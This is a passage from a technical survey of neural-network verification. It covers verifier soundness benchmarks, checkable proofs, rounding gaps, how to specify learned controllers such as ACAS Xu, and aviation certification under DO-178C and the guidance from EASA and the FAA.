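*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points but correct ones at most other inputs, so that an ordinary search is unlikely to find these counterexamples. The 26 networks, which contain 206 counterexamples, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, another well-known verifier. The α,β-CROWN team proposed versions of the benchmark for the competition. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 version was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

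Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into networks. The verifier must determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The answer is yes for 50 of the networks and no for the other 50. The organizers are considering using known answers like these to judge results in future competitions, which would require little extra work. But such problems can only reveal bugs, and a verifier that solves all of them may still fail on a different kind of network.

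### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also supply evidence for each result. A counterexample is itself evidence, but a claim that none exists needs a proof that a separate program, the proof checker, can confirm. This approach makes sense if the checker is much simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible.

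The proof consists of a tree of cases and a short calculation for each case. For the earlier network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, write $z = y + r$ with $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. To prove that $z$ stays below 1.2, assume that $z \ge 1.2$ and look for a contradiction in each case:

- If the unit is active, $r = x-y$. Adding this to $z = y+r$ gives $z = x$, and $x \le 1$. Hence $1.2 \le 1$, which is false.
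- If the unit is inactive, $r = 0$, so $z = y$, and $y \le 1$. Again $1.2 \le 1$.

The checker has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that each sum is correct, regardless of how the verifier found them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction of this kind.

Marabou produces such proofs. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it could make rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a separate checker in Imandra, where they could also prove it correct. *PICID* (2025) describes this as the only formally verified checker of its kind, but the checker doesn't support basic optimizations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. The verifier presented in *PICID*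 writes its proofs in Alethe, a format existing checkers can read.

Long proofs are another obstacle. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens them by 37 to 82 percent on average and reduces checking time by 30 to 88 percent. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) outlines a method, then still in progress, for making proofs more compact. It proves the property for a simplified network, then proves that the simplified network's outputs cover those of the original. Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, and the organizers of VNN-COMP describe making them compulsory as a long-term goal.

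Another option is to prove part of a verifier correct once, instead of checking each of its results. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that splits problems into smaller ones. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and does not rule out bugs elsewhere in the tool.

None of this closes the gap between real and machine arithmetic. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues had a formal proof of correctness and still issued false certificates for networks that round. The same gap affects proofs about whole control loops. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, prove that a car with a neural controller never leaves the road in a crosswind, however long it drives. The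 proof requires the controller's output $u$ to satisfy

$$|u + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$$

whenever the current sensor reading $x_0$ and the previous one $x_1$ are both between −3.25 and 3.25. Their specification language, Vehicle, treats all these quantities as real numbers.

A safety margin could fix this. If a verifier proved the property with a limit of 1.24 and a separate analysis showed that rounding changes $u$ by less than 0.01, the deployed controller would satisfy the original limit. Murray's certifier works similarly, and Fluctuat already computes such rounding bounds for ordinary control code.

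### Fixing the machine

The last remedy is to fix the deployment environment before verification starts. Engineers would specify the processor, the compiler, the precision and the order of every sum, and the verifier would follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions like these, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

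*TAO* (2025) mentions libraries that give reproducible results on graphics processors, but they are considerably slower and require considerable engineering work. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of decimal or binary places, is an alternative with a bounded rounding error.

Small controllers on flight computers are a much easier case. A sequential C program can evaluate a network as small as those of ACAS Xu in a fixed order, and Airbus's flight-control computers are already deterministic. Engineers would have to verify the network again after any change to the compiler or processor that affects the arithmetic. Aviation authorities would still ask for evidence that the verifier works, a process called tool qualification.

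## What can be proved of a system that has no intended semantics?

Even a qualified verifier needs a property to prove. Astrée's property was the absence of run-time errors, which Blanchet and colleagues tied to the program's intended semantics. Nobody writes the weights of a trained network, so one can argue that Astrée's success has no counterpart for learned policies:

1. Analyzers succeeded because the absence of run-time errors is a specification that a tool can read off the code.
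2. A trained network has few such errors to exclude.
3. No designer meant anything by the individual weights, so no inner step of the network can count as a bug.
4. A proof therefore needs a specification from outside the network, and often there is none.

The argument holds up well for policies that steer by camera, but it fails for ACAS Xu and makes Airbus's starting position look better than it was.

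### Implicit specifications

In 2003 Blanchet and colleagues conceded that "failure" is hard to define without a formal specification. They settled for the absence of run-time errors, a requirement in every specification of critical software. A tool can extract the exact conditions for avoiding these errors from the source code. For example, a programmer who writes a division must intend the divisor to be nonzero, since the line makes no sense otherwise.

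The team could not see Airbus's block diagrams, and the only other specifications that Mauborgne mentions were French comments in the code. So the team relied on implicit specifications, rules so obvious that nobody writes them down. One was that the program must have no run-time errors, because such an error would stop it. The team added another, that integers should behave like ordinary whole numbers and never wrap around.

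Even an obvious rule can flag code that does what the programmer wants. Some programmers deliberately convert signed integers to unsigned ones, compute through the overflow and convert back. With 32-bit integers, 2 − 5 then gives 4,294,967,293, which becomes −3 on conversion. The final result is what the programmer wanted, but Astrée raised an alarm because the intermediate number does not fit a signed integer. In his slides, Mauborgne proposes evaluating such expressions a second time as if the programmer had left out the conversion, and keeping only the alarms that occur both times. Here the second evaluation gives −3 directly, so the alarm disappears. The slides do not explain how an analyzer should do this with bounds instead of single values.

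The absence of run-time errors is also a very weak requirement. A flight-control program that held every control surface in the neutral position would crash the airplane without a single run-time error. Airbus needed other evidence that its control laws were right. Astrée never provided that evidence for flight software, but people now ask network verifiers to provide it for learned policies.

### Run-time errors in a network

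A small ReLU controller performs a fixed list of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. It has no division, and no array index depends on its inputs. It could still overflow, but even loose bounds usually rule this out. Suppose the inputs are at most 1 in absolute value and each layer multiplies that bound by at most 1,000. After seven layers, the number in an ACAS Xu network, no value exceeds $10^{21}$ in absolute value. Single precision goes up to about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so plain intervals are enough to prove that this network cannot overflow.

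Other networks can produce invalid numbers more easily. Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into probabilities:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_1}+\dots+e^{x_n}}.$$

For scores of 100 and 99, both exponentials exceed the single-precision limit and become infinite. Dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Programmers avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score, which does not change the probabilities in exact arithmetic. The scores become 0 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that such details appear only in low-level source code, which a verifier that reads an ONNX file never examines.

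An invalid number (NaN) can make a policy choose an unsafe action. Programs often pick the best action by starting with the first one and replacing it whenever a later action has a better score. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so if a faulty sensor value turns all the scores into NaN, the program keeps the first action. In the numbering that Christensen and colleagues use for collision avoidance, the first advisory is "clear of conflict," so the program would issue that advisory even if there were a conflict.

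The code that runs a network is therefore worth checking for run-time errors, as the software verifiers tested on NeuroCodeBench try to do. But proving that the code has no such errors shows even less about a policy than about ordinary control software, because so much of the policy's behavior depends on the weights.

### Weights that nobody chose

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output. In the first, every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and a short calculation shows that it returns the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for inputs 4 and 9. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes.

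For inputs 10 and 0, the second network returns 10.853. A reader might guess that it should also return the larger input, but whether 10.853 is an error depends entirely on what somebody wanted the network to do. Even if they wanted the maximum, the error can't be traced to one particular weight. Changing the 0.33 to 0 would bring this output within 0.1 of 10, and so would changing a weight of 0.97 in the output layer to 0.89. Either change would also affect the outputs for other inputs.

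An engineer can't prove a network correct one step at a time. In the interpolation function G_P, by contrast, the programmer meant one index to be one more than another, and using that fact removed hundreds of alarms. Daggitt and colleagues say that a network has no semantically meaningful decomposition, so their proofs treat it as a single block.

Interpretability research may partly change this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automatically discovering circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behavior, with provable guarantees. If that succeeds, engineers will be able to explain some of a network's inner steps. But explaining what a circuit computes doesn't establish what it should compute, so they would still need a standard from elsewhere.

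A network also has some intended semantics. Its designers choose the training data and the training objective, and they usually have a purpose they can explain in ordinary language. Their intention concerns the whole function that the network computes, and it is hard to state precisely enough for a proof.

### Substitutes for a full specification

Researchers verify several kinds of property in place of a full specification. One way to judge each of them is to look for a bad policy that satisfies it:

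| Property | What a proof establishes | A bad policy that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | small changes to a given input do not change the action | always takes the same action |
| Monotonicity | the output never moves the wrong way as an input grows | a braking controller that never brakes |
| Input-output rule | no forbidden action for a stated range of inputs | turns toward the intruder when only "clear of conflict" is forbidden |
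| Agreement with a reference | the same action as a trusted table or controller | copies a faulty reference exactly |
| Closed-loop safety | no unsafe state in a model of the whole system | safe only because the modeled intruder never turns |

Local robustness is the most studied of these. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

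Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain its popularity in *The CAISAR Platform*. For inputs such as images and text, writing down what the network should do is often impractical or impossible, but anyone can state this formula because it requires no knowledge of what the image shows. For the same reason, the proof does not establish that the network's answer for $x$ was right.

Robustness cannot hold for every input unless the network is useless. Suppose a classifier were robust at radius 8/255 around every image. One can turn any photo into any other of the same size in 32 steps, changing each color value by at most 8 per step. The class could not change at any step, so all images would have the same class. Likewise, a useful policy has to switch actions somewhere, and it cannot be robust near the switch. Confidence-based robustness, one of the variants that *Neural Network Verification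 is a Programming Language Challenge* describes, allows for this by exempting inputs close to the border between two answers.

Ideally, verifiers would check robustness for every input that the network can meet in operation, but in most cases nobody has a precise definition of that set. They usually check only small boxes around examples from a dataset instead, so a proof does not extend to situations unlike any in the data.

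Monotonicity requires that $f(x) \le f(x')$ whenever $x \le x'$. It suits quantities with a natural order, such as the gap to the car in front, where a controller should never brake less as the gap shrinks. It makes no sense for a compass angle, since −180 and 180 degrees are the same heading.

Input-output rules can express actual knowledge about a task. Their usual form, as Manino and colleagues give it, is

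$$x \in D_{\text{in}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}.$$

Property 3 of the ACAS Xu benchmark forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It came from engineers who had designed the collision avoidance software. Such rules are meaningful but incomplete, since each covers only part of the input space and excludes only some of the wrong answers there.

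A proof can show that a network agrees with a reference, within a set tolerance, on every input in a given region. One example in *The CAISAR Platform* requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs in a five-dimensional box. Such a proof is useful when engineers have reasons to trust the original network and then retrain it or store its weights with fewer digits.

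Closed-loop safety comes closest to what people want from a controller, because it concerns the outcome. Bak and Tran found collisions in a system whose networks researchers had mostly verified individually. Proving closed-loop safety requires a model of the plant, the sensors and any other vehicles, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

### A lookup table as the specification

ACAS Xu has a specification, which the fourth premise says is often missing. The system's intended function is that the intruder should not enter the envelope around the aircraft (Pagetti, 2023). The lookup table is much more detailed and gives an advisory for every point on its grid. It is a complete specification for a network that replaces it, because every grid point has exactly one right answer.

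People normally train a network because nobody can write down the function they want, but here the function already existed and took up too much memory.

A Safety Net uses the table to guarantee the network's behavior. Let $T(x)$ be the table's advisory at grid point $x$ and $N(x)$ the network's. Engineers run the network on the whole grid before deployment and record the set of disagreements,

$$E = \{\, x : N(x) \ne T(x) \,\}.$$

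In flight, a check module first looks for the current state in $E$:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} T(x) & \text{if } x \in E,\\ N(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The combined system $S$ agrees with the table at every grid point. The proof needs no bounds on the network, because there are few enough grid points to try them all, and it does not depend on the network's quality. A network that always returned "clear of conflict" would also give a correct system, but $E$ would then have to store every turn that the table contains.

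Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built Safety Nets for VerticalCAS (VCAS) and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS. They trained the networks on every grid point and tested them on the same points, because the goal is to memorize the table and the grid has no other inputs. In most of machine learning this would be a serious mistake, because the test would not measure performance on new inputs.

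They tried networks of different depths and widths with three activation functions, and trained each version five times. ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. It also helped to train the networks to predict only the best advisory instead of the scores of all advisories. For smaller networks, this typically reduced the number of stored exceptions by a factor of ten or more. The final systems were as follows, with the numbers of exceptions calculated from the average agreement:

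| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

An advisory takes less than 0.1 milliseconds to compute on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one per second. Memory is a bigger concern. At about 223 MiB, the VCAS system fits in a recent flight management computer, but not in the older avionics that Julian and colleagues had in mind. The exceptions take up nearly all of that space, at about 280 bytes each in the current software. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB.

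These systems are much smaller than the real ones. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, but the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,000 feet per second. For each part of the system that HCAS covers with 53,792 states, the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion on a grid of similar spacing. The exact compression by Boniol and colleagues is a strong alternative because it needs no network.

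### Between the grid points

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. The DLR system rounds each state to the nearest one before choosing an advisory, so its guarantee covers the rounded states. Whether the advisory also suits the actual state depends on the grid spacing. Some table-based versions interpolate between the scores at neighboring points, so they may give a different advisory from the Safety Net in the same situation.

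*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), which introduced Safety Nets, covered the space between grid points. It divided the input space into boxes with table entries at their corners. The network passed on a box if every advisory it could give inside the box matched the table's advisory at one or more corners. To pass, the network must therefore give a single advisory throughout a box whose corners all agree, but where the corners differ, it may place the border between advisories anywhere inside the box.

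This check needs a verifier, since a box contains far too many points to test one by one. The study first used DeepPoly's linear bounds. Boxes that DeepPoly could not settle went to Reluplex and Planet, two slower solvers that split cases. Any box still without a proof went into the safety net with its table entries, so a failed proof used some memory but did not stop the project.

Even so, the method was too slow for the whole table. The study fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters with no time left before the loss of vertical separation. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes, compared with about 37 billion for the full input space. According to Christensen and colleagues, the networks agreed with the table in about 95 to 96 percent of cases.

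*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops a certification argument for the same hybrid design. The argument uses the table as the formal specification, so any fault in the table carries over to the hybrid. Pagetti's one-line function is about keeping intruders away, and agreement with the table does not prove that, so someone still has to show that the table itself keeps aircraft apart.

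### A runway in pixels

A network that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera receives only the brightness of each pixel. If it instead received the aircraft's sideways position $d$ in meters, with negative values to the left of the center line, it would be easy to write a useful rule, such as "whenever $d < -1$, steer right." For the camera-based network, the same rule has to begin with "whenever the image shows that the aircraft is more than a meter to the left." No one can define that set of images with a formula, because the same position looks different when the paint is worn, the ground is wet, or the sun is low.

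Bollig makes the same point about a classifier for animals. Specifying when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and if people could do it, they probably wouldn't need the network.

It is also impossible to list the right answer for every input. Even for a small color image with 3,072 values, each an integer from 0 to 255, there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, a number with 7,399 digits. Nearly all of them look like noise, and no one could say what a policy should do with them.

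Local robustness can still be proved, but it does not cover small changes in camera position. A box around one photo of a runway contains that photo with slight noise in every pixel. When the camera moves half a meter to the side, many pixels along the painted lines change from dark to bright, so the new photo falls far outside the box.

A more promising approach starts from the physical situation and works toward the pixels. Let $g(s,c)$ be the image that the camera produces when the aircraft is in state $s$ under conditions $c$, such as the lighting. Engineers can then require that

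$$f\big(g(s,c)\big) \text{ steers right for all } c \text{ and all } s \text{ with } d < -1.$$

This rule refers to the runway only through the aircraft's position, so it needs no definition of a runway in pixels. It does need $g$, a model of the camera and everything in front of it. In the VNN-COMP taxiway benchmark, $g$ is a trained network with four inputs.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also puts networks into specifications, to verify robustness against realistic changes in the input data. It acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification. If the image generator never produces a puddle on the runway, the proof does not cover puddles. Engineers could extend the proof to all images within some distance of a generated one, but they would then have to show that every real image is that close to a generated one, and they could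 support this only with measurements.

Sensors with simpler physics make the problem easier. A LiDAR measures the distance to surrounding surfaces with laser pulses, so its readings can be predicted geometrically from the positions of the vehicle and the walls. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), a case study of a small racing car steered by LiDAR, found that verification was strongly correlated with safe behavior when the real surroundings resembled the model.

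### Languages for writing specifications

Even when engineers know what they want to prove, the standard input format for verifiers can make it hard to express. VNN-LIB 1.0, the language used in the competition, could describe only one network at a time. The one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines for a single image, because every pixel needed its own limits. The language also had no precise grammar, so tools accepted slightly different versions of it.

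Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal grammar, rules for number types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. They checked the consistency of the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda. Queries can now cover several networks, or several copies of one. Apart from a line for the version number, a monotonicity query for a network with one input could look like this:

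```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The solver searches for inputs A and C that satisfy both assertions, meaning that the larger input gives a smaller output. If there are none, the network is monotonic. The `equal-to` line lets the solver reuse its bounds for both copies. Queries can also refer to values inside a network, though engineers rarely have a reason to constrain them.

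A query that uses the word `real` allows the solver to treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, with the understanding that the result may be wrong for the network that runs. If the query instead names a machine format such as `float32`, the solver must account for rounding to comply.

VNN-LIB's foundations still have a gap, because each query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output." Roy and colleagues therefore list what a definition of the network format must supply and leave the rest of the standard independent of it. A working group has been preparing such a definition for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. The new query language has still been adopted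 quickly, and Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in it.

CAISAR, another CEA tool, lets engineers write properties at a higher level and translates them for nine existing verifiers. If a property is too complex for a verifier's input language, CAISAR builds part of it into the network as extra operations. The verifier then receives an ordinary network with a simple condition on its output.

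### Deriving a specification from the system

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, describes a language of the same name that connects a property of the network to the safety of the system around it. The example of a car in a crosswind shows where such a property can come from. The road is 6 units wide, so the car's position $p$ must stay between −3 and 3. The sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step.

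At each step, the car moves by its velocity plus the wind. If neither changed, the next move would equal the last one, $p_{k+1}-p_k$. The controller adds $u$ to the velocity, and the wind changes by some amount $w$, so

$$p_{k+2} = 2p_{k+1} - p_k + u + w.$$

The controller has only the sensor readings $x_0$ (current) and $x_1$ (previous). Replacing $2p_{k+1}-p_k$ with $2x_0-x_1$ introduces an error of at most $2\times0.25+0.25=0.75$. The wind can add another 1. To keep the position below 3 in size, the rest has to stay below $3-0.75-1=1.25$:

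$$|u + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25.$$

The verifier checked this condition in the earlier proof. While the car is on the road, the readings are within 3.25 of the center, so the network has to satisfy the condition only for those readings. If it does, then whenever two consecutive positions are on the road, the next one is too, and by induction the car never leaves the road. The specification comes from the width of the road and the limits on the wind and the sensor, and its derivation does not depend on what the weights mean.

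The network itself does not work in these units. It receives readings rescaled from $[-4,4]$ to $[0,1]$, so the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. With the rescaled readings $z_0$ and $z_1$, a counterexample has to satisfy

$$16z_0 - 8z_1 + u \le 2.75 \quad\text{or}\quad 16z_0 - 8z_1 + u \ge 5.25.$$

An engineer who saw only these lines would struggle to tell whether they were right. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Vehicle narrows the gap by letting engineers write the rule and the rescaling in the original units, then generating the verifier's queries automatically. It also exports the rule to a proof assistant, where the rule serves as an assumption in the proof about the car. The 2026 version works with four proof assistants, and Daggitt and colleagues used it to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

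People still have to find the right rule. Daggitt and colleagues expect this to take deep expertise in the problem domain but no fundamentally new methods, since engineers have long broken down proofs about ordinary systems in this way. That expectation is reasonable for the car, whose two distance inputs are rescaled with a line of arithmetic. If the car steered by camera, engineers would need to model the camera, the light and the road surface before they could write the rule, because all three would affect how a position on the road becomes the network's input.

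## What do aviation authorities accept as evidence?

A proof of the right rule helps an aircraft maker only if aviation authorities accept it. For ordinary software, the authorities in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C, a standard that an international committee completed in 2011. Its predecessor, DO-178B, was in force when Airbus started using Astrée.

### From requirements to code

Engineers first work out what could happen if each function of the aircraft fails. The worst outcome sets the design assurance level (DAL) of the software involved:

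| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | each condition within each decision |
| B | hazardous | both outcomes of each decision |
| C | major | each statement |
| D | minor | the requirements only |
| E | none | no objectives |

DO-178C requires more thorough software development and checking at higher levels. Level A has 71 objectives, while level D has 26. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the limit for a function such as flight control at $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, but DO-178C doesn't require anyone to measure such a rate for software.

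Engineers break system requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and finally into code. Each piece has to trace to the one above it, because code that traces to no requirement may do something unintended. For the rate limiter that Astrée bounded with octagons, a high-level requirement might be that the output changes by at most D per pass. A low-level requirement would specify what happens when the difference reaches D, and a line of C would implement that.

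Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If a line never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. At level A, a decision such as `if (a && b)` needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only `a` false and one with only `b` false. Together they show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

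### Credit for a proof

DO-178B let applicants propose formal methods as an alternative to the usual checks, but gave little guidance. Slides from the PHM Society (2010) list what the committee wanted DO-178C to add, including documentation of abstractions and assumptions, and ways to avoid false hypotheses.

DO-333 is a supplement under which a formal analysis can replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must define the method precisely, justify its soundness, and state and justify every assumption. For Astrée, the assumptions include the declared sensor ranges and the maximum flight time. To replace tests with an analysis of source code, the applicant must also show that the property still holds in the compiled code. The applicant must always run some tests on the real computer.

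DO-178C requires source code to be accurate and consistent, an objective that covers overflow, floating-point arithmetic, uninitialized variables and worst-case execution time. Astrée, Fluctuat and aiT each address part of this objective, but none of them shows that the code meets its functional requirements, which is a separate objective.

Airbus has also used proofs for functional requirements. Delmas and Souyris mention that it successfully introduced theorem proving for limited parts of its software. On the A380, proofs with a tool called Caveat replaced unit tests for some functions. It is harder to tell from published accounts how much official credit Airbus has claimed for Astrée.

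A tool needs qualification if engineers rely on its output without checking it. DO-330 defines five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest, and the evidence each requires. A code generator for level A software needs level 1, because a bug in the generator could put errors into the flight software. An analyzer can miss errors but can't introduce them, so level 5 is enough if its results replace only the check that it automates. The evidence for level 5 is mainly a description of what the tool should do and tests in the user's own environment. If the analyzer's proofs also justify dropping other checks on level A or B software, it needs level 4, which adds evidence about how its developers specified and tested it.

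Network verifiers would have to meet the same requirements, and their record of wrong verdicts would make them harder to qualify. If a verifier produces proofs, engineers could qualify just the proof checker instead of the whole verifier.

### What the weights do to this process

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why engineers learn almost nothing about a network from the usual coverage measures. The code that evaluates a network is a few loops of multiplications and additions, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. Engineers could demand tests that put every ReLU unit in both states, but a handful of inputs might achieve that for 300 units and leave nearly all of the $2^{300}$ combinations of states untested. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) adds that coverage of a network can't reveal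 a missing requirement or insufficient training data.

In a neural network, the line of code that multiplies a weight by an input traces to the requirement to evaluate the network, but no requirement explains why the weight has a particular value, such as 0.33. Cofer concludes that the traceability objectives are irrelevant for such models.

Engineers can still trace the weights to the training run that produced them, the data used, and the requirements the data had to meet. If a network misjudges wet runways, they can check whether the training data contained any. Engineers can also trace a property of the whole network to a requirement on the system, as Daggitt and colleagues did when they derived the limit of 1.25 from the width of the road. Only a property of this kind constrains what the network does, because a policy can be bad even when its training data is perfectly documented.

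### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose to write general guidance before approving applications. Its central idea is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the way a network learns from data. Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, sets objectives for this process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them alongside the characteristics that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants applicants to turn into requirements:

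| Subject | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | the conditions in which the network must work | the border between intended and unintended behavior |
| Data | complete, accurate and correctly labeled | covers all valid input values |
| Generalization | a quantified bound on performance with new inputs | expected error and level of confidence |
| Robustness | acceptable behavior under noise and in adverse conditions | sensitivity of the output to input changes |
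| Deployment | conversion for the aircraft must not degrade the model | evidence about the deployed system |

The other subjects depend on the operating domain, since data can be complete only for a stated range of conditions. Generalization is harder to demonstrate. According to Christensen and colleagues, statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correct behavior across a large input space.

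EASA has been exploring formal analysis of networks as a possible means of compliance but does not prescribe it. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use for these objectives. MLEAP, a research project for EASA, assessed some candidate tools and methods. EASA (2024) listed representative data, guarantees of generalization and robustness among the topics when it published the final report.

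EASA's limits on what it will consider matter more for flight control. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) report that EASA would initially accept only networks trained offline on labeled examples, and none at levels A or B. Many learned policies would not qualify because they come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The ACAS Xu networks meet the training condition because they learned from a table.

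A draft of Issue 3, published on June 3, 2026, extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until August 12.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 overview for Asian and Pacific authorities listed only the first proposal (EASA, 2026).

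### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA started from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it prefers to use existing certification processes wherever they work and to start with functions whose failure would do little harm. Initial approvals will cover only learned systems, whose weights stay fixed after deployment, and not learning systems, which keep changing. Where existing methods aren't sufficient, the applicant and the FAA agree on acceptable evidence for that one project and record it in an issue paper.

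Both authorities take part in a committee, formed in 2019, that is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 (formerly AS6983) in the United States. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and give a target date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

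The first edition will cover only networks trained offline on labeled examples, up to level C. The committee has left reinforcement learning for the second edition, and EUROCAE has scheduled a preparatory report on it for June 2027. The FAA is also concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the resulting network. Two training runs that follow the same process can produce networks that behave differently.

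### The Collins trial

EASA and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace tested whether formal methods could provide some of this evidence. Their study, published in April 2023, used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Mechanics use the estimates on the ground.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, formulated requirements on the estimate as mathematical properties. Stability, which here has nothing to do with stable control, limits how far the estimate may move when the inputs change slightly:

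$$\|x'-x\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x')-f(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Under monotonicity, for example, the estimate should not rise just because the signs of wear increase.

These requirements apply to all inputs, but the team checked local versions at the points of the test dataset so that they could use existing verifiers efficiently. They combined abstract interpretation with simulations that searched for violations, which can leave some cases undecided.

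Kirov and colleagues consider the approach applicable, and EASA reports that it produced concrete evidence on stability, robustness and intended behavior. EASA also says that the tools need to scale better, but its summary does not include counts of proved and unproved cases. Kirov and colleagues did not determine how closely the local checks approximate the global requirements, leaving that for future work. Without a bound on that difference, the proofs cover only the neighborhoods of the test points. The problem is also a VNN-COMP benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues describe three networks and three types of property for it.

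Another Collins study examined a network that is closer to a learned policy than the bearing estimator, which controls nothing. Cofer reports that the company used Marabou to analyze a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The company confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

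Collins has since addressed the gap between test points for networks with few inputs. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) divides the whole input space into regions and uses an abstract interpretation tool to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a proof fails, the method adds data and divides the region further. Collins used this method to verify a network for an avionics function. The method gives the kind of generalization bound that EASA asks for, without any statistical assumption, but it requires a source of correct answers for the added data.

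### Statistical guarantees

For a large network, an engineer could test random inputs and estimate how often it fails. If $N$ independent tests produce no failure, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below about

$$p = \frac{3}{N},$$

because $(1-p)^N$ is then about 0.05. Confirming a rate of $10^{-9}$ takes about 3 billion tests. A controller that makes a decision every second makes 3,600 an hour, so if any wrong decision could be catastrophic, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires about 11 trillion tests.

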